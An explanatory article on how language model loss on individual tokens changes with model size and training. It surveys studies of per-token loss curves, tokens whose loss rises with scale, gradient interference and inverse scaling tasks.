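# How language model loss on individual tokens and examples changes with scale

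## What does a language model's average loss average over?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually follows. The average loss over a large body of text falls along a smooth curve as developers make a model bigger, give it more data or train it for longer, and the curve is regular enough that they use it to plan expensive training runs. But the average covers millions of predictions, and most of them do not follow that curve. Some improve suddenly, some improve gradually, some stay the same and some get worse.

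### Tokens and the loss on one prediction

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons why models do not use only whole words. Many languages, including Chinese, put no spaces between words. Every language also keeps gaining words, so a fixed word list would always be missing some, but parts of words can be combined to represent the new ones.

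The same textbook separates distinct words from running words. Its example, a sentence about a picnic, has 16 running words but only 14 distinct ones, because "the" occurs three times. A language model predicts each "the" separately, from different preceding text, and one may be much easier to predict than another. The model's average loss is an average over *token instances*, each of which is one token at a particular place in a text, with the context before it.

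Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate a single prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The *per-token loss*, also called surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss does not depend on how the model spread the rest of its probability over other tokens.

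The unit depends on the logarithm. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Probability given to the actual next token | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certainty) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.018 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |
| 1 in 50,257 (a blind guess from GPT-2's vocabulary) | 10.82 | 15.62 |

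Because the loss is logarithmic, multiplying a token's probability by a given factor always changes the loss on that token by the same amount. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 lowers the loss by 2.30 nats, as does raising it from 1 in 10 to certainty. Someone reading the model's output would probably notice only the second change.

### The average and its power law

The *aggregate loss* is the mean of the per-token losses over an evaluation text. Its exponential is the *perplexity*, so a mean loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Losses on single tokens are even harder to compare, because a token instance under one scheme may not exist under the other.

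A language model's average loss mainly reflects the tokens it predicts badly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss on every token of a large test text for Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

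The smooth curve is a power law, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write as

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

Here a is the quantity that the developers increase, and L(a) is the aggregate loss at that value. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls, and k sets the size of the part that can fall. E is the floor that the loss approaches as a grows. Plotting L(a) − E against a on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

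The quantity a is the *scaling axis*. Three common axes are the number of training steps, the amount of training data, and the size of the model. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Wang and colleagues instead measure it by computation per token, because some of their models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such curves to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Their formulas for parameters and data had no floor, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

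Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The other two terms are the loss added by using a finite model and by training it on finite data. Scaling only the model or only the data can therefore leave the loss above the entropy. For example, if N grows while D stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β, and more data would lower it further.

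### One training run or many finished models

"The loss falls with scale" can describe two comparisons. In one, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run. In the other, they compare finished models of different sizes, each trained in its own run. Studies of per-token loss use both comparisons and sometimes mix them.

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, on a schedule that ends when the run ends. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a checkpoint from midway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended at that point. They argue that this misled Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one schedule length for all their models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a tenfold increase in computing budget should go toward a model 5.5 times larger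 and only 1.8 times more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion.

Still, checkpoints take little extra compute to collect, and they carry information about finished models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected losses from 485 models and found that adding intermediate checkpoints made predictions of a larger model's loss much more accurate, as long as the fit excluded roughly the first 10% of each run. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that checkpoints sometimes made the fitted curves more stable, but that the effect varied with other fitting choices. Both results are about aggregate loss, so they don't show that a token which improves late in a run is also one that only large models predict well.

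Much of the evidence on single tokens comes from four studies that vary different things. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed small models through training. Michaud and colleagues compared finished models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints from training runs of six sizes of Meta's OPT models. Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of the three axes. They tuned the training of each model separately in the data and model size experiments, and they gave every run in the data experiment its own complete schedule, which avoids the midway problem.

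| Study | What varies | Models | Token instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Steps and model size | Checkpoints of six models, 125 million to 175 billion parameters | Part of a validation set |
| Michaud and colleagues | Model size | Finished models, 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) | About 10 million |
| Chang and colleagues | Steps | Five runs of a 124-million-parameter model, 222 checkpoints each | 1 million |
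| Wang and colleagues | Steps, data and model size, separately | One main run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model; 50 runs with 1 to 35 billion training tokens; 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters | A fixed validation set; 1 million curves released |

### How researchers record the loss on single tokens

The method is much the same in all four. The researchers choose a fixed set of token instances from text that the model never trains on, so that a low loss cannot come simply from having memorised the passage. They give a checkpoint the true text before each chosen token and record the probability it assigns to the token that actually follows. They repeat this with the next checkpoint or model on exactly the same instances, because otherwise a lower loss could come from easier text rather than a better model.

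The result is a large table of losses, with a row for each token instance and a column for each checkpoint or model. A row, read from left to right, is one token's curve. The mean of a column is the aggregate loss at that point:

L(a) = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ(a)

where ℓᵢ(a) is the loss on token instance i and n is the number of instances. The familiar scaling curve keeps the column means and throws the rows away.

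A row shows changes in more detail when the columns are closer together. Chang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at the start of training, when models change fastest, and widened the gap to 25,000 steps by the end.

Rows are also much noisier than column means. A token's loss can rise at one checkpoint and fall back at the next, with no lasting change in what the model can predict. If these jumps were independent across tokens, the mean over a million tokens would move only a thousandth as much as a typical single token. But some of the variation is shared, and averaging over tokens does not remove it. Choshen and colleagues report that the random starting values of the parameters alone can change a model's loss by up to 4%. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also vary between checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found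 that, for models with a billion parameters, accuracy on one set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. Averaging over several checkpoints made such scores more reliable.

Researchers handle the noise in different ways, which affects what they find. Chang and colleagues fit each row with a flexible smooth curve that can both rise and fall. Wang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with a single main rise or fall, which suits a token whose loss changes once but would miss some detail in one whose loss changes several times. Xia and colleagues test each row for an upward, downward or flat trend and leave out rows that fit none of these. Only about 60% of their tokens fell into a category, so their percentages describe the less noisy part of the data.

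Although a single token's loss curve is hard to interpret, much of its shape depends on the token and its context. When Chang and colleagues repeated training with new random starting values and a new data order, the fitted curve for a token instance was typically closer to the same instance's curve in the other run than to the curves of 99.93% of other instances. Peaks and dips often recurred in the same places.

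### Four tokens with a smooth average

Suppose an evaluation text has four token instances, A to D, and a developer trains five models, each ten times the size of the last. Every token starts at a loss of 4 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The loss on A falls to 0 at 10^7 parameters, on B at 10^8, on C at 10^9 and on D at 10^10. Losses on real tokens rarely reach 0, because the next token is rarely certain. The last column shows a different text, whose four tokens all improve gradually and at the same rate.

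| Parameters | A | B | C | D | Mean of A to D | Each of four gradual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10^8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10^9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean loss on tokens A to D falls by one nat with every tenfold increase in model size. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the mean follows a straight line, even though the loss on none of the four tokens changes gradually. Adding models at many sizes in between would reveal a staircase, because there are so few tokens. In a text of a million tokens, one such drop would lower the mean by only four millionths of a nat. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss by less than the one before, so theories that build scaling laws out of discrete steps have to explain why the gains shrink in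 that way.

The four gradual tokens have the same mean loss as A, B, C and D at all five model sizes, but the models predict the two texts differently. At 10^8 parameters, both texts have a mean loss of 2 nats and a perplexity of 7.4. On the first text, the model assigns a probability of 100% to each of A and B and about 2% to each of C and D, while on the second it assigns about 14% to every token. Other combinations of token losses give the same means, including some in which the loss on one token rises with scale. If the loss falls by 2 nats on each of three tokens and rises by 2 on the fourth, the mean still falls by 1.

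The mean alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and the separate curves can distinguish them only as finely as the spacing of the models allows. With one model for every tenfold increase in size, the column for A shows only that its loss fell somewhere between 10^6 and 10^7 parameters. Determining whether it fell all at once or gradually over that range would require more models.

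## Which predictions improve, stall or get worse as models grow?

In the example with tokens A to D, every loss was either 4 nats or 0, and no prediction got worse. Real text has tokens at every level of loss. As models grow, the loss on some tokens has little room left to fall, on others it barely changes, and on others it rises.

### Where the loss sits

Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of the Pythia models on held-out text from the Pile, a public collection of writing from 22 kinds of source. Losses close to zero were already the most common, and became more so as the models grew. Each adds little to the mean loss. About 500 tokens predicted with a probability of 0.99 add as much as one token predicted with a probability of 1 in 150.

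Michaud and colleagues multiplied each level of loss by how common it was and found that tokens at roughly 5 to 10 bits make up most of the mean loss, though the exact range depended on model size. Much of the improvement in mean loss can therefore come from tokens that the model still usually gets wrong.

The Pythia plot of token losses does not have two peaks. If real tokens behaved like A to D, it would have one peak for tokens the model had learned to predict and another for the rest, and larger models would move tokens from the high-loss peak to the low-loss one. The lack of two peaks counts against the simplest step-like picture, in which all tokens start at one shared loss and end at another. Losses could still fall in steps if the steps differed between tokens. One token could drop from 9 bits to 6 and another from 5 to 1, and a mixture of many such drops would fill the gap between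 the peaks. Michaud and colleagues found some abrupt drops on single tokens, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes.

The mean loss of the six smaller Pythia models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they measured the exponent.

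*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that when two models have the same mean loss, differences in the variance or skew of their losses may reflect differences in what they can do.

### The effect of position

How much a token's loss improves with scale depends partly on the token's position. Near the start of a passage, a language model has little preceding text to use. Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss fell as a power law in a token's position within a context of 1,024 tokens. Larger models did steadily better at every position except the first, where size made little difference. No text precedes the first token, so the best any model can do is match how often each token comes first, which even a small model can learn.

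Larger models also improved more quickly over the first few tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that they can detect patterns from less text. But the researchers also found that fairly small models trained only on 8-token contexts could beat the largest 1,024-token models on very early tokens. A model with such a short context can use all its capacity on those positions. The large models therefore still had some loss on those tokens that a differently trained model could avoid.

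Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, looked at position again with two models of 468 million and 1.2 billion parameters, each of which they trained on 400 billion tokens of the Pile. They fitted the average loss at position i with

L(i) = a₀ / (1 + a₁·(i − 1)) + a₂

Here a₂ is the level that the loss approaches late in the passage, a₀ is roughly the gap between the first token and the last, and a₁ sets how quickly the gap closes. The formula accounted for about 98% of the variation between positions in both finished models. Putting their fitted values into it gives these losses, in nats:

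| Position in the passage | 468 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters | Advantage of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.124 | 5.045 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 2.959 | 2.838 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 2.008 | 1.885 | 0.123 |
| 1,024 | 1.879 | 1.757 | 0.122 |

About two thirds of the total fall in loss happens within the first ten tokens. The larger model's advantage is smallest at the first position, in line with the older result, but it is nearly the same at position 10 as at position 1,024. So in this pair, the larger model did not gain mainly by making better use of distant text. However, two models that differ in size by less than a factor of three are weak evidence for a general rule.

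Improvement also depended less on position as training went on. Kaplan and colleagues saw models learn short-range patterns before longer-range ones. In the runs by Xiong and colleagues, a₀ and a₁ settled after about 40% of training. After that, almost all the improvement came from a₂, so the loss fell by about the same amount at every position.

These are averages over all tokens at a given position, and different kinds of word respond differently to extra context. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) varied how much preceding text the open models GPT-2 and GPT-J could use. Most of the gains came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. For most kinds of word, GPT-J's loss settled once the model had between 16 and 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their loss kept falling as the context grew, and with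 162 tokens they became easier to predict than common nouns. This is presumably because a name has often appeared earlier in the text.

### Sorting tokens by their trend

A token's position or part of speech isn't enough to tell whether its loss will rise or fall as models grow. Xia and colleagues tried to answer this for each token separately, using OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. All six had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. They tested the models on the first 2,048 tokens of each of 50 texts from a collection of Project Gutenberg books, which gave 102,350 pairs of a context and its next token. The patterns were similar on Wikipedia and on film subtitles.

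They worked with perplexity rather than loss. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. They chose a starting checkpoint j, for example the one 10% of the way through training, and divided the token's perplexity at each later checkpoint i by its perplexity at j. Then they fitted a straight line:

PPLᵢ / PPLⱼ = α + β·(i − j)

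The sign of the slope β, and a test of whether chance could easily produce such a slope, decided the class.

| Class | Rule | How Xia and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | β above 0, with a p-value below 0.05 | Forgetting |
| Downward | β below 0, with a p-value below 0.05 | Still learning |
| Stagnated | Neither of these, and the first and last perplexities both lie within 5% of the series average | Already learned |
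| Unclassified | Everything else | Too variable to place |

When the starting checkpoint was later, perplexity stagnated on more tokens and rose or fell on fewer. All three classes contained substantial numbers of tokens. The unclassified tokens, about 40% of the total, had no consistent pattern across model sizes. When the analysis started at 10% of training, their average perplexity fell, rose and fell again slightly in the three smaller models, and fell or stayed flat in the three larger ones.

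The rule counts a token as stagnated if its perplexity stays flat, however high it is. A token that stays at a probability of 0.001 throughout training would count as stagnated, as would one that stays at 0.99, so "already learned" is a stronger description than the rule supports. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their newer study by grouping tokens according to when their main drop in loss occurs, with separate groups for learned and unlearned tokens.

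A straight line also can't describe perplexity that changes direction. If a token's perplexity rises for the first half of the period and falls for the second, its class depends on the size of each movement and on the starting checkpoint. This matters because perplexity changed direction for many of the most interesting tokens.

### Which tokens stall and which rise

The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the later pieces of split words. Xia and colleagues give a sample passage from a glossary of flying terms, in which the tokenizer splits "pendulum" into "P", "end" and "ulum". After the first two pieces, very few continuations make sense, so a model can predict such a token correctly early on.

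Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of its training had also stagnated in the larger models, but tokens that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in the smaller ones. A larger model's stagnated tokens therefore roughly include those of a smaller model, plus others that are still improving in the smaller model.

*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that, in four model families, larger models ended up predicting rare words more accurately. Models of all sizes learned to predict these words in the later part of training.

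The upward-trend tokens, which appeared in every OPT model, were harder to interpret. Their perplexity typically fell in the first 10% of training and then rose. For tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it also rose in larger models but then fell again. Xia and colleagues call this double descent, a term for an error that falls, rises and then falls a second time. For tokens whose perplexity rose in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, it also rose in all the larger models and fell again only in the largest.

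For tokens whose loss rose in the 175-billion-parameter model after 10% of its training, the loss was still falling in the smaller models. For tokens whose loss rose after 20% of the largest model's training, it also rose in the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, but only at the very end of their training. A small model may therefore finish training before the loss starts to rise, or while it is still rising, whereas a larger one reaches the point where the loss falls again.

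Some of the upward trends must be noise, because a test at the 5% level will sometimes find a slope in a series that has none, and Xia and colleagues ran it on more than 100,000 series for each model. But noise in one model would not make the same tokens trend upward in several others, so much of the effect has to come from the tokens and their contexts.

Another reason for caution about the double descent is that the curves showing it are averages over a whole group of tokens. If loss rises early on some of the tokens and falls late on others, the average will rise and then fall, even if no single token does both. The evidence is good that predictions for the group get worse and later recover on average, but weaker that individual tokens follow the same path.

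Xia and colleagues also compared the upward-trend tokens with other tokens by part of speech and position in the text, and found no obvious difference. They concluded that the upward-trend tokens must share some property of language, but could not identify it.

### Models with equal perplexity

The comparisons so far are between models trained with the same amount of compute. Xia and colleagues also compared models with the same perplexity on the whole validation set. When a small model late in training and a large model early in training had the same overall perplexity, they also had about the same perplexity on stagnated tokens, downward tokens and most groups of upward tokens.

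On this account, size matters mainly because it lets a model reach a lower overall loss. What a model can predict depends on the loss it has reached, and models of all sizes learn to make these predictions in roughly the same order.

The one clear exception was the set of tokens that Xia and colleagues had chosen for their rising curves in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On these tokens, that model's curve kept climbing, while the larger models' curves overlapped and came back down. This gap may come partly from how the tokens were chosen. Selecting cases in which one model did badly would make it look worse than the others even if all of them were equally likely to do badly on such tokens.

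The same pattern appeared in tests of ability. Xia and colleagues tested models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They put two solved examples in the prompt for each question and counted the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer. Average accuracy closely tracked validation perplexity, regardless of model size. Smaller models did better than larger ones when given equal training computation, apart from the very smallest, but larger models did better when all were trained on the same number of tokens.

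They then compared 12 tasks where accuracy rises steadily with model size and 6 where it stays low and then jumps. On the 6 tasks with a jump, accuracy climbed steeply once validation perplexity dropped below 8 (a loss of about 2.1 nats). At that point, the perplexities of right and wrong answers also began to separate in the two largest models. On the 12 steady tasks, the two perplexities fell together and separated only near the end. Accuracy on these tasks improved because perplexity fell faster for the right answers.

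Some of the jumps looked less sudden when Xia and colleagues followed the 6 tasks through the checkpoints of a training run instead of comparing only finished models. Accuracy fluctuated a lot but grew gradually.

All of these results come from one family of models with the same tokenizer and training data. Xia and colleagues warn that perplexity could track task performance less closely across models that differ in these respects. The overlapping curves are also averages over groups of tokens or tasks, so two models with matching curves could still predict many individual tokens differently.

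### Text that small models predict better

Larger models predict human writing better overall, but Xia and colleagues looked for text that they predict worse. They first tried to create some by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones. They expected larger models to assign lower probability to the damaged text, but perplexity still mostly fell as the models grew, even when every token was random. They attribute this to larger models adapting better to whatever is in the context, including noise. Perplexity on the random text was extremely high, but still far below that of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

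Larger models also had lower perplexity on false statements, taken from the wrong answers to the 74 BIG-Bench tasks.

Xia and colleagues finally succeeded by using the models to generate the text. At each step, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each possible next token from the 125-million-parameter model's. They discarded tokens with a negative difference, rescaled the remaining differences to sum to 1, and picked the next token from those that remained.

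One prompt in the experiment was "Fortunately, the day wasn't all". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model gives the next token "that" a probability of 0.45 and "bad" 0.35, while the large model gives "that" 0.30 and "bad" 0.60. Subtracting the large model's probabilities from the small model's gives "that" a score of 0.15 and "bad" a score of −0.25, so "bad" is eliminated. In the actual experiment, the large model on its own continued with "bad", and the subtraction method produced "that great".

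Xia and colleagues used the 125-million and 30-billion-parameter OPT models to continue the first five tokens of validation documents, generating 50 more tokens for each. Perplexity on the resulting texts rose with model size, including across the three intermediate sizes that were not used to generate them. GPT-Neo, a separate family of models trained on the Pile, showed the same trend, so the effect was not limited to OPT. It also held for texts of 100 and 500 tokens.

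The texts were mostly grammatical but made little sense. "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great" has correct syntax but the wrong sentiment. The same text also describes someone who wakes her husband and discovers that she is still asleep. Xia and colleagues suggest that small models already handle the form of language well, and that larger models mostly add other kinds of knowledge.

Across training checkpoints, the smallest model's perplexity on these texts fell throughout. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell at first and then rose, and the larger models' perplexity rose. Xia and colleagues infer that every model at first improves on such text, and that the smallest never gets past this stage. This is an extrapolation for the larger models, because the early fall is visible only in the other two.

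A rise in loss on these generated texts is a good thing. A model's probabilities for the next token always sum to 1, so when a larger model gives more probability to "bad", it must give less to other tokens, including "that". But on the upward-trend tokens in the Gutenberg books, a rise in loss means the model became worse at predicting what a person actually wrote.

Models with equal perplexity on ordinary writing can still behave differently on text generated to bring out their differences. When Xia and colleagues plotted perplexity on the generated texts against validation perplexity, the curves for different model sizes separated.

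### Evidence from newer models

Later studies with other models support parts of this picture, although they measure different things. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers, the usual design for language models, and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The study compared the models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training data. When n = 1, the probability depends only on how common the word is.

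In every model, the predictions first came to resemble the probabilities for n = 1, then those for n = 2, and so on up to n = 5. As the resemblance to longer sequences grew, the resemblance to shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. This agrees with the finding that models of different sizes learn in a similar order, and extends it to designs that Xia and colleagues did not test. But a correlation over tens of thousands of words doesn't show which of those words became harder to predict.

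Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of the change in loss goes in the wrong direction. They trained six models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and recorded the change in loss on each token, Δℓᵢ, between one training step and the step twice as far into training. Their measure of interference is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

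D is 0 if the loss on every token moves in the same direction, and 1 if the rises and falls cancel out completely. If three losses fall by 2 nats and a fourth rises by 2, D is 0.5.

In all of their models, the fall in mean loss slowed abruptly at around step 5,000 or 6,000, from about 0.375 nats per doubling of training steps to about 0.025. The loss on a typical token was still changing a lot, as the average size of a change, in either direction, only fell from 0.75 nats to 0.5. But D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which means that more of these changes cancelled out. At D = 0.95, out of every 100 nats of total movement, 52.5 are improvements and 47.5 are deteriorations.

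Mircea and colleagues compared only two checkpoints at a time, so a brief jump in a token's loss counted as much as a permanent one. These figures therefore do not mean that nearly half of all tokens had a lasting upward trend. Interference was higher when they used checkpoints closer together, as expected if some of the movement is temporary. Xia and colleagues required a consistent slope over many checkpoints, which excludes most brief jumps. Both studies found that losses on many tokens rise while the mean is falling. Mircea and colleagues also found that, after the slowdown, the larger models had less interference than the smaller ones.

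*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies a kind of prediction that got worse for a time during training. The researchers tested a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on sentences with two names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Early in training, its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, then recovered. Meanwhile, the mean loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell at every checkpoint the researchers tested, from 3.734 nats at step 1,000 to 3.140 at step 2,000, 2.801 at step 5,000 and 2.677 at step 10,000.

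## Why does the loss on some predictions rise?

The loss on a token can rise because the model has improved. If the token is an unlikely continuation, a better model correctly gives it less probability. The loss can also rise because training on other text moved the parameters in a direction that hurts this prediction, or because the model learned a pattern that holds in most text but not here.

### Unlikely tokens

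Suppose A comes next 99% of the time in some contexts, and B 1% of the time. The table gives three models' losses in nats. The expected loss is the average of the losses on A and B, weighted by their true probabilities. For the small model, it is 0.99 × 0.051 + 0.01 × 3.00, or 0.081.

| Model | Probability given to A | Probability given to B | Loss if A follows | Loss if B follows | Expected loss |
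|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 3.00 | 0.081 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.070 |

The large model's loss on B is 1.6 nats higher than the small model's. But the large model's probabilities match the true chances exactly, so no model could have a lower expected loss. If the evaluation text contains B at this point, the loss curve for that token instance rises with scale, and a researcher who looked only at that curve would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

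The loss on B rises again from the large model to the overconfident one, and this time the model is worse. But the loss falls whenever A follows, which is 99% of the time. So a model can be worse even if its loss falls on most tokens.

Nobody knows how many of the upward-trend tokens in the OPT models are like B. If a model only learns that a token is unlikely, its loss on that token should rise and then level off, but the average loss on some groups of OPT tokens rose and then fell again. The loss could still fall after rising if larger models use a clue that smaller ones miss. For example, a medium-sized model may learn that people take their coffee with milk, and so give "salt" a lower probability. A larger model might give "salt" a higher probability because someone swapped the sugar for salt three paragraphs earlier.

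### Competition between examples

The abrupt slowdown that Mircea and colleagues found in the mean loss, which they call *loss deceleration*, gives a second explanation. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the loss curve is close to two straight lines, a steep one followed by a shallow one. After the slowdown, the loss at step T is roughly

L(T) = L_d · (t_d / T)^(r_d)

Here t_d is the step where the lines meet, L_d is the loss at that step, and r_d is the steepness of the second line. Mircea and colleagues fitted this formula to their own six models and to two larger open models called OLMo.

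| Model size (parameters) | Loss at the slowdown, L_d | Rate afterwards, r_d | Fall in loss per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% |

Larger models therefore reach a lower loss before their improvement slows, and they improve faster afterwards. The OLMo figures are not quite comparable because its developers used larger batches and longer passages.

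To explain the slowdown, Mircea and colleagues looked at gradients. The gradient for a token is a list with one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that token would change if the parameter increased slightly. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of +3 for one token and −2 for another. Lowering the parameter reduces the loss on the first token and raises it on the second. For each parameter, the researchers measured this opposition with

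D_g = 1 − |Σ gᵢ| / Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient for token i. In the example, D_g is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. They then averaged over parameters. Computing exact gradients for every token would have cost about a thousand times more, so they used an approximation. On models of up to 144 million parameters they checked it against the exact values, and it behaved in the same way but understated the opposition.

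Gradients already opposed each other strongly at the start of training, and this opposition peaked around the time of the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues call the resulting state *zero-sum learning*. The workshop abstract *Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning* states a strong form of the hypothesis, that the model can't improve its loss on one token without worsening it on another. The measurements support only a weaker claim, because the mean loss kept falling and some improvements must therefore have outweighed the harm.

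Cancellation, where rises in loss on some tokens offset falls on others, contributed far more to the slowdown than the shrinking of individual changes did. The change in mean loss equals the average size of the change on a token multiplied by 1 − D, where D is the interference between those changes. The fall in average size alone would have made progress 1.5 times slower. The rise in D, which cut 1 − D from 0.5 to 0.05, would have made it 10 times slower. After the slowdown, the loss also became less sharply curved along the direction of each training step, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that steps had become too large and overshot the best values for some tokens.

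However, interference can be high even when the model has room for both predictions. In the example with A and B, moving from the small model to the large one gives a D of about 0.57, even though the change is purely an improvement. Gradients can also become more opposed as the model improves. For a parameter that only shifts probability between A and B, D_g is 0.32 when the model gives A a probability of 0.95, and exactly 1 when it reaches the correct 0.99, because the many small pulls towards A then balance the few strong pulls towards B. Even a perfect predictor of uncertain text would therefore have completely opposed gradients. Some of what Mircea and colleagues measured is probably this unavoidable opposition, and their measure can't separate it from competition that a better model could avoid.

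The lower interference in larger models is better evidence that some interference is avoidable. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more directions in which its parameters can move, including more that help many tokens at once. Consistent with this, they found more parameters with low opposition in the larger models, although the larger models' gradients were slightly more opposed when averaged over all parameters.

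This can explain only part of the benefit of size. Most of the larger models' advantage at the slowdown was present by step 32 of training, long before interference rose sharply. For example, the 37-million-parameter model's loss was 0.76 nats lower than the 14-million-parameter model's at step 32 and 0.45 nats lower at step 8,192.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also seems to matter. In a 144-million-parameter model, the optimizer AdEMAMix typically caused less interference after the slowdown than the standard AdamW, and the loss fell slightly faster. If this holds in larger models, developers could prevent some of the rises in loss without adding parameters.

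### Habits that grow stronger with scale

A model can also get worse at a task because it has become better at something else. *Inverse scaling* is a fall in performance on a task as the model's overall loss improves. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. They tested the 99 submissions on several model families, including some that entrants could not access, so that nobody could tailor a task to one family's quirks. Eleven tasks won a third prize. The judges gave no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks were not convincing evidence that the failure would matter in practice.

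People found the tasks easy, and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks by four suspected causes:

| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | 4 | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates a common human error | 1 | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
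| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | A beagle is not a type of what: dog or pigeon? | "dog" |
| The solved examples in the prompt share a misleading pattern | 2 | After ten examples where good bets win and bad bets lose, a bad bet wins. Was it the right decision? | "Yes" |

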